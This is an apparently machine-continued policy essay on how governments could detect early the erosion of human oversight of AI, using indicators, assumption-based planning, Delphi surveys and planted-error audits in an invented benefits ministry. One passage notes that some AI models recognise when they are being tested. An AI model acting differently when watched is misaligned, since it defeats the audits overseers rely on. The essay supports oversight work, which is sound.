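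These duties were due to take effect in August 2026. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing them to December 2027 at the latest for uses such as benefits decisions, and to August 2028 for AI built into regulated products such as medical devices. The proposal was a sign, almost nine months ahead, that the duties might be delayed.

The Commission argued that the technical standards that companies would use to show compliance were not ready, and that some countries had not yet set up authorities to enforce the rules. Applying the law anyway might have produced a lot of paperwork without much better oversight. Supporters also wanted to reduce costs for smaller European companies. Critics replied that public bodies and companies would keep adopting these systems while the people affected by them went without protection for longer.

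A postponement leaves existing oversight in place but widens the gap between the use of AI and the rules for checking it, which matters more if use is growing quickly. Whether the delay counts as erosion depends partly on what happens during it. If the EU finishes the standards and its members hire inspectors, the duties may work better in 2027 than they would have in 2026. A second postponement, or authorities still without staff, would be a much clearer sign of erosion.

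In the United States, the main dispute is over whether states may regulate AI. Republicans in Congress tried in 2025 to stop states from enforcing their own AI laws for ten years, but the Senate voted 99 to 1 in July to remove the proposal from a budget bill. In December, President Trump signed an executive order telling the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. He also threatened in the order to withhold some federal broadband money from states whose laws the administration considered too burdensome.

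Supporters of the order argue that fifty different sets of rules would be expensive to follow, particularly for start-ups, and would help China catch up. They also point out that AI models cross state borders, which is a reasonable argument for national rules. The order called for a national framework and exempted some state laws, including those on child safety. An executive order can't repeal a state law by itself, so its effect depends on the courts, Congress and how many states don't legislate for fear of losing money.

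Since January 2026, California's law on advanced AI has required large developers to report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days, or within 24 hours if there is an imminent danger to life. The law defines such incidents narrowly, and the Medicare breach might not have qualified. Even so, it gives the state a right to information that companies could otherwise choose to withhold. Trump's order asked the Federal Communications Commission to consider a federal reporting standard that would override conflicting state ones. Oversight would improve if the federal standard were equally strict and covered the whole country. But if the courts struck down California's rule before a replacement existed, the state would lose its right to this information while its inspectors, budget and formal responsibilities stayed the same.

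## Which methods could detect erosion of AI oversight early

Oversight of AI can erode without any announcement, as when a benefits official stops reading drafts or a regulator fails to replace its fourth engineer. These changes are harder to notice than a court striking down California's reporting rule, which everyone concerned would know about the same day. To catch them, a public body needs a method that can detect slow decline inside an institution early enough to act. The method must also produce warnings that could turn out wrong, because officials learn nothing from a warning that fits every outcome.

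The table rates how well seven methods could detect each form of erosion. Ratings marked E are based on evidence, usually a few past cases, and those marked A are based on argument.

| Method | AI becomes harder to monitor | Reviewers stop checking | Public bodies lose capacity | Laws are weak or late | Lead time | What would count as wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open scan | Fair (A) | Poor (A) | Poor (E) | Fair (E) | Up to ten years (E) | A serious decline was not on the list |
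| Delphi survey | Fair (A) | Poor (A) | Fair (A) | Fair (A) | Decades, but with unreliable dates (E) | A predicted loss has not happened by the stated year |
| Tournament | Fair if asked (E) | Good if asked (A) | Good if asked (A) | Good if asked (A) | Mostly under a year (E) | A poor Brier score |
| Scenarios | Describe it (E) | Describe it (E) | Tend to omit it (E) | Tend to omit it (E) | Up to several years (E) | Events fall outside every scenario |
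| Technology assessment | Good if asked (E) | Good if asked (A) | Fair (E) | Good if asked (E) | Often short, because reports are slow (E) | Later evidence contradicts the findings |
| Net assessment | Good (A) | Fair (A) | Good (A) | Fair (A) | Years (A) | A gap closes that analysts expected to widen |
| Indicators | Good (E) | Good (A) | Good (E) | Good (E) | Months to years (A) | A threshold is crossed but oversight is sound, or oversight fails and no threshold is crossed |

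Nobody has compared these methods on the same slow decline in oversight, so even the judgements marked E are tentative. Scenarios can describe a decline vividly, but they don't show whether it is happening. Forecasting tournaments and technology assessments can work well once someone thinks to ask the right question.

Open scans rate poorly at covering public bodies because past scans left out funding cuts and readiness to regulate. A scan that starts from institutions can do better. *Anticipatory Data Governance in the Age of AI* (Zable and Verhulst, 2026) describes two workshops in which nineteen practitioners looked for changes in how governments and others manage data. The seven signals it reports include three slow losses of the ability to see or control something: public bodies struggling to maintain their data systems, rules diverging between agencies and countries, and institutions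 losing sight of how others use their data once AI developers have trained on it.

The workshops attached no probabilities to the signals, so nobody can score them. The researchers also kept only developments that came up in both workshops and among several kinds of institution. That rule reduces false alarms, but it would have excluded the newsletter item about a signing target in one foreign benefits office.

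A British scanning programme led by Defra sensibly kept a database of items that experts had judged implausible. The scanners drew on these items in later scans, according to *Integrating horizon scanning and strategic risk prioritisation using a weight of evidence* (Garnett, Lickorish and colleagues, 2016). The paper cites an estimate that a weak signal can take five to ten years to mature into a trend, so an item may become useful only the third or fourth time scanners read it. It also finds that officials have less confidence in scans because the early information often comes from fringe sources. A ministry is more likely to act on a measurement from its own offices.

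### Indicators and warning

An indicator is a measurement chosen in advance because a change in it would suggest that a particular future is approaching. American intelligence agencies began compiling lists of indicators in about 1948 to watch for Soviet preparations for war. Cynthia Grabo, who specialised in warning for the US government from 1949 to 1980, wrote a classified textbook on the method in the early 1970s, and a shortened version was later published.

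*Anticipating Surprise* (Grabo, 2002) distinguishes an indicator, a step an opponent might take before attacking, from an indication, evidence that the opponent is taking that step. Managers raising the signing target would be an indicator of weakening oversight, and the newsletter's report that one office has done so would be an indication. An absence can also be an indication, such as when an annual inspection report fails to appear.

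To compile their lists, analysts used logic and history to work out what any army must do before it attacks, such as moving ammunition. They added what they knew of the particular country's military doctrine and its actions in recent crises. A list for AI oversight could start with what any reviewer needs (time, information and the authority to say no), then add the ministry's own procedures and the lessons of past failures such as the FAA's supervision of Boeing.

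Grabo did not think a list was enough. Even a major crisis involves only a small fraction of the steps on a full list, and intelligence agencies detect only some of those. Ticking off items, she wrote, "has never produced warning, and it never will". A ministry that waited for most of its forty indicators to turn red would act too late.

For crises that build slowly, which she considered the usual kind, she recommended a chronology. Analysts record every odd event under the date when it happened, not the date when they heard of it, and note how reliable the report is. An invented chronology for the benefits ministry shows why the dates matter:

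| When it happened | When the ministry heard | Event |
|---|---|---|
| March 2027 | March 2027 | The supplier's software stops giving written reasons |
| April 2027 | January 2028 | One office raises its signing target |
| May 2027 | November 2027 | The office's most experienced reviewer resigns |
| June 2027 | July 2027 | Officials in the office begin to override fewer drafts |

The reports of the four events arrived over ten months and would have looked unrelated. The events themselves happened within four months, and listing them by date of occurrence suggests an explanation for the change in overrides.

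Grabo also warned against paying too much attention to the latest news. Indications often became scarcer in the last ten days or two weeks before an attack because the preparations were complete, and analysts could mistake the quiet for a reduced threat. Similarly, officials in a benefits office could stop complaining that they have no time to read drafts because they have stopped reading them, which could look like an improvement.

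The method's indicators can show that a danger is growing without showing how much time remains. The agencies once sorted indicators into long-range and short-range ones, but dropped the distinction after finding it misleading. Some of the Soviet units that invaded Czechoslovakia in August 1968 had mobilised and moved to the border in May.

The evidence that indicators worked in intelligence is thin. Grabo reports that analysts who used the method correctly forecast both North Korea's attack on the South in 1950 and China's entry into the war, but that few people believed them. She was a practitioner defending her craft, and she gives no count of false alarms, though she describes one. After the invasion of Czechoslovakia, the officials it had surprised most worried for some time that the Soviet Union would invade Romania next, despite almost no sign of troops gathering there.

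Grabo also found that the most accurate judgements in a crisis often came from a minority within each agency, and that adding more people tended to dilute them. This seems to conflict with the tournaments, in which averaging many forecasts improved accuracy. The tournament evidence is much stronger, because Grabo studied past crises in which the majority had been surprised. A scanning body could average its members' probabilities and still publish the dissenters' reasons.

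An army preparing to attack follows a plan, so analysts can work out the steps in advance. The erosion of oversight is harder to predict because nobody plans for officials to stop reading what they are supposed to review. But a government can inspect its own records, which Cold War analysts could not do with Soviet ones.

A warning that AI oversight is eroding may not be simply right or wrong. Ikani (2025), in *Beyond the Binary*, challenges the practice of sorting intelligence warnings into successes and failures. A warning about a benefits office could be right that oversight had lapsed, wrong about the cause and too late to help.

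### Listing what a safeguard depends on

Assumption-based planning is a systematic way to choose what to watch. RAND, an American research institute, developed it for the US Army around the end of the Cold War, when planners could no longer rely on a single most likely future. Planners start with an existing plan and ask what has to be true for it to work.

*Assumption-Based Planning* (Dewar, Builder and colleagues, 1993) sets out five steps. Planners list the assumptions whose failure would force a significant change in the plan, then identify which of them could plausibly fail within the planning period. They then choose signposts, which are events or thresholds that clearly show an assumption is weakening. Finally, they define shaping actions, usually meant to keep an assumption true, and hedging actions, which prepare for its failure. For a picnic that assumes dry weather, clearing a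 space indoors beforehand is a hedging action.

Here is how a ministry might apply the method to the rule that an official must sign every benefit decision. The thresholds are invented.

| Assumption | Signpost | Shaping action | Hedging action |
|---|---|---|---|
| Officials have time to read each draft | Median time falls below three minutes | Cap the daily caseload | Train reserve reviewers |
| Officials can judge a claim unaided | They catch fewer than 70% of planted errors | Give them some claims without AI | Keep a small team that never uses it |
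| Officials can disagree without being punished | A manager sets a limit on overrides | Ban such limits | Open a confidential line to the auditor |
| The software shows its reasons | A new version omits them | Require reasons in the contract | Keep the old version available |
| Outsiders can inspect the system | Two of the auditor's five engineering posts stay empty for six months | Raise the pay | Arrange help from a university |

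Unstated assumptions are the hardest to find and often the most important. RAND found 23 assumptions in a draft of the Army's future doctrine, eight of them unstated. Dewar, in a later book also called *Assumption-Based Planning*, adds that the original assumptions of a successful plan can become so much a part of an organisation's routines that nobody thinks to question them. Whoever wrote the signature rule may have assumed that an official would see twenty cases a day, and thought this too obvious to write down. An official who sees 300 a day can still obey the rule, even though that assumption no longer holds.

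In a Delphi exercise, RAND asked Army officers and researchers to imagine that they had just woken from thirty years of sleep and had to guess the Army's new role. They could first ask ten yes-or-no questions about the world, and their choice of questions showed which changes they thought possible and important. A regulator could ask its own staff to imagine waking in 2036 and wanting to know whether people still controlled a ministry's benefits software. Staff might ask whether any official had rejected a draft that month, or whether the ministry could pay claimants with the software switched off. These questions would also make good indicators of whether oversight was eroding.

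Some assumptions are much easier to monitor than others. In the Army exercise, signposts about technology were fairly clear because a rival has to demonstrate a weapon before deploying it. Political signposts were more ambiguous. The planners wanted to know whether the United Nations was replacing the United States as the world's policeman, but concluded that even several UN interventions in a row would not settle the question. For AI oversight, an empty engineering post is a clear signpost, but observers would have to infer a regulator's loss of independence from several smaller events.

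The method also deals directly with lead time. A planner can safely wait for a signpost only if

warning time > time needed to respond

Suppose the supplier must give three months' notice before it removes written reasons from the software, but the ministry would need a year to buy another system. The notice would come too late, so the ministry should write a requirement for written reasons into the contract now. If it can predict a rise in caseload six months ahead and train extra reviewers in two months, it can wait. Where no warning is likely, it should act now unless it could respond quickly enough after the assumption fails.

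The case for assumption-based planning is mostly argument. Dewar and colleagues accept that nothing done in the short term can prove that a planning method works, and that watching one plan over time can't either without a rival plan for comparison. They judge the method by whether planners find it useful, which is a weak test. One of Dewar's own examples is mixed. In late 2000 his team pointed out to a manufacturer that its plans assumed the economic boom would continue. The head of planning agreed to consider a downturn, but the market fell before the company had finished doing so.

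### What experts can add to the list

People inside an organisation know its assumptions best, but Dewar and colleagues suggest that outsiders may be better at imagining how those assumptions could fail. One way to consult outsiders is a policy Delphi, which is meant to collect the range of opinions and the reasons behind them rather than produce a shared estimate.

Ojanen and colleagues used this method for their 2024 survey on European AI governance. Of the 203 people they invited, 29 answered one or both of the two rounds. In the first round, 81% thought it likely or very likely that AI would develop too fast for governments to keep up over the next ten years. Unlike most of the Japanese topics, this question let experts predict a loss.

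The researchers also asked separately how desirable and how probable some developments were. Of the respondents, 86% considered strong global governance of AI by the end of the decade desirable, but only 28% thought it likely. Planners could use gaps like this to find weak assumptions, since a policy is at risk if it depends on something experts want but do not expect. In addition, 84% of respondents rated resources for enforcement as important, which is a reason to track inspectors' posts and budgets as well as changes in the law.

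The survey would need changes before it could serve as an early-warning system. The researchers received only three responses from industry over the two rounds, which they think may have increased support for formal regulation. They gave participants only general findings from the first round. Just 12 people answered both rounds, so if opinion had shifted, it would have been hard to tell whether people had changed their minds or different people had replied. The question about governments keeping up also doesn't specify a measure, so the 81% figure can't be checked in 2034.

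The OECD's *Using foresight to anticipate emerging critical risks*, by Polchar (2024), combines more techniques. Governments gather signals through horizon scanning, patent analysis, crowd forecasting and generative AI. They then use futures wheels, which are diagrams of a change's direct and indirect consequences. Cross-impact analysis examines how one development would alter the chance of another, and scenarios called "Risk-Worlds" show how risks might interact in different futures.

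Cross-impact analysis suits erosion of oversight because the four forms can reinforce one another. Analysts might judge, for example, that careless reviewing has a 20% chance of going unnoticed for a year if the auditor has all five of its engineers, but a 60% chance if it has only two. The auditor's vacancies would then belong on the benefits ministry's list of indicators, even though the auditor is a separate organisation. The OECD also emphasises understanding risks "at source", by studying vulnerabilities and connections. Here, that means monitoring reviewers' workloads before wrong decisions reach claimants.

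The method belongs to a seven-step framework whose later steps include emergency exercises, flexible plans and carrying out recommendations. The OECD's *Implementing the Framework on Management of Emerging Critical Risks* compares how four countries manage such risks, and suggests that finding a risk is often easier than acting on it. Ireland produces two national risk assessments but has not held regular exercises for emerging risks. The US Department of Homeland Security has no single office responsible for comprehensive risk assessment. Israel's cabinet approves a national risk document that binds every ministry, but getting resources for recommendations remains difficult there too. The comparison relies on documents, a questionnaire and interviews with officials. It rates countries' procedures and does not assess whether their warnings came true.

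### When overrides fall from 8% to 2%

An invented example shows how a ministry could use indicators in practice. In 2027 its officials override 8% of the benefit decisions that software drafts for them, and in 2028 they override 2%. Overrides alone can't show whether the software improved or checking lapsed, so each year auditors plant known mistakes in 100 drafts and stop any wrong letters before they reach claimants. If every override corrects a real mistake,

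share of drafts with mistakes = override rate / share of planted errors caught

This gives very different results for the same fall in overrides:

| | 2027 | 2028, if the software improved | 2028, if checking lapsed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drafts overridden | 8% | 2% | 2% |
| Planted errors caught | 80% | 80% | 20% |
| Drafts with mistakes | 10% | 2.5% | 10% |
| Drafts whose mistakes reach claimants | 2% | 0.5% | 8% |

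Both changes can also happen together. Suppose that in 2028 the software's mistakes had halved to 5% of drafts, but officials caught 40% of the planted errors. The share of drafts reaching claimants with a mistake would then have risen to 3%.

The test needs enough planted errors to distinguish a real change in the catch rate from chance. With 100 planted errors, chance would rarely move an 80% catch rate by more than about eight percentage points. With only ten, officials who catch 80% of errors on average would catch six or fewer in about one test in eight. The planted errors also need to resemble real ones, which auditors could ensure by copying mistakes that claimants have exposed on appeal.

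Large tests in every office would be expensive, so the ministry might begin with a cruder alarm that sounds when an office's override rate falls by more than half in a year. Suppose it has 100 offices and checking has lapsed in ten of them. The alarm detects 80% of lapses but also sounds in 20% of the offices where checking is sound. It will sound in eight of the ten lapsed offices and 18 of the 90 sound ones. The chance that an office with an alarm has really lapsed is therefore

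8 / (8 + 18) ≈ 31%

The ministry then runs a quick test with a few planted errors in those 26 offices. If this second alarm has the same detection and false-alarm rates, and its mistakes are independent of the first alarm's, it will sound in an average of 6.4 of the eight lapsed offices and 3.6 of the 18 sound ones:

6.4 / (6.4 + 3.6) = 64%

It matters a great deal that the two alarms are independent. Suppose the ministry had instead used a fall in the time spent on each case as its second alarm. Better software could reduce both overrides and reading time, so the same harmless change might set off both alarms. If the second alarm went off in 60% of the sound offices that had already set off the first, the probability of erosion would be 6.4 / (6.4 + 10.8), or about 37%, so the second alarm would have added very little.

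The ministry can weigh each response as it would weigh a single check, by multiplying the harm prevented by the probability of a lapse and comparing the result with the cost. Assume that a lapse in one office would cause £500,000 of harm over the next year and that each action below would prevent all of it:

| Evidence | Probability of a lapse | Action it could justify | Cost | Probability needed |
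|---|---|---|---|---|
| No alarm | About 3% | Routine monitoring | Small | Very low |
| One alarm | 31% | A full test with 100 planted errors, and retraining if officials fail | £100,000 | 20% |
| Two independent alarms | 64% | A lower caseload and a second reader for each decision | £250,000 | 50% |
| Two alarms and a failed full test | Well above 90% | Suspending AI drafts in the office | £400,000 | 80% |

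Only 31% of the alarms are correct, so the response to an alarm should require few resources and be easy to reverse. Even two alarms would be a poor reason to discipline an official.

The ministry would not know the alarm's detection and false-alarm rates at first. It could estimate them by running full tests in a random sample of offices, including some where no alarm had sounded, because testing only after alarms would not reveal lapses the alarm missed.

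### Who should do the watching

People can game any measure that affects them. A manager who knows that a low override rate attracts auditors could tell officials to reject 5% of drafts at random. The rate would look healthy, but the officials would catch only about five of 100 planted errors. Dewar and colleagues therefore prefer signposts that are hard to misrepresent, and suggest that bodies other than the planners should monitor some of them. Officials might still learn to recognise planted errors, so auditors would have to keep changing them. Auditors should also insert the errors after the software has finished each draft, because some AI models already recognise when people are testing them.

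A more serious objection is that AI companies hold much of the evidence. One respondent to Ojanen and colleagues complained in 2024 that developers had promised Britain early access to their models for testing and had not provided it. Public bodies can still monitor a good deal without the companies, because their own records include overrides, reading times, appeals and vacancies. They can also treat access as an indicator by recording how many days testers wait for a new model, how many requests a developer refuses, and whether it stops sending data it used to send.

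Plentiful data can create false confidence. In 1961 American analysts had better sources in East Berlin than almost anywhere else in the communist world, and Grabo recalls that they were confident somebody would leak any important plan. The closure of the border surprised them. A regulator that receives thousands of pages from a company every month could also wrongly assume that it would learn of any important problem.

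The scanning body may also belong to the government whose oversight is weakening. Grabo describes how superiors' attitudes affect what analysts report. Some analysts who thought an attack unlikely played down evidence of a military build-up or left it out. She also thinks warnings in 1950 failed partly because American leaders were reluctant to accept intelligence that might require a change of policy. Officials who monitor their own minister's safeguards would probably feel similar pressure, even if nobody told them what to write.

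Placing the scanners under the legislature would reduce this pressure. They could belong to its audit office, which already has staff who inspect ministries. In the US, committees chose nearly all the subjects the Office of Technology Assessment studied, and Congress could close it by removing its funding. This history suggests that the law should require the scanners to publish the same measures every year, whether or not a committee asks, and should fund them for several years at a time. Where the governing party usually controls parliament, opposition members would also need equal seats on the board and the right to demand an inquiry. These arguments are based on a few cases, and a determined majority could still repeal the law.

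Setting the triggers in advance would help no matter which body employs the scanners. For example, a legislature could decide that if an office catches fewer than 70% of planted errors in two consecutive quarters, the ministry must cut the office's caseload within thirty days or explain in writing why not. Scanners would then compare each result with the original standard instead of last year's figure, which would make it harder for a gradual decline to become normal. They would also need less courage to raise the alarm, because the legislature would already have decided when to raise it.

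If a trigger goes off too often, ministers will learn to answer with a standard letter, and if it is too lenient, a ministry can point to it as proof that all is well. The legislature should therefore be able to change a trigger, but only if the scanners publish results under both the old and new versions for at least two years. The requirement to reply in writing is worth keeping in any version. Grabo held that a warning does not exist until it reaches the policymaker, and a signed reply would prove that the minister had received the warning.
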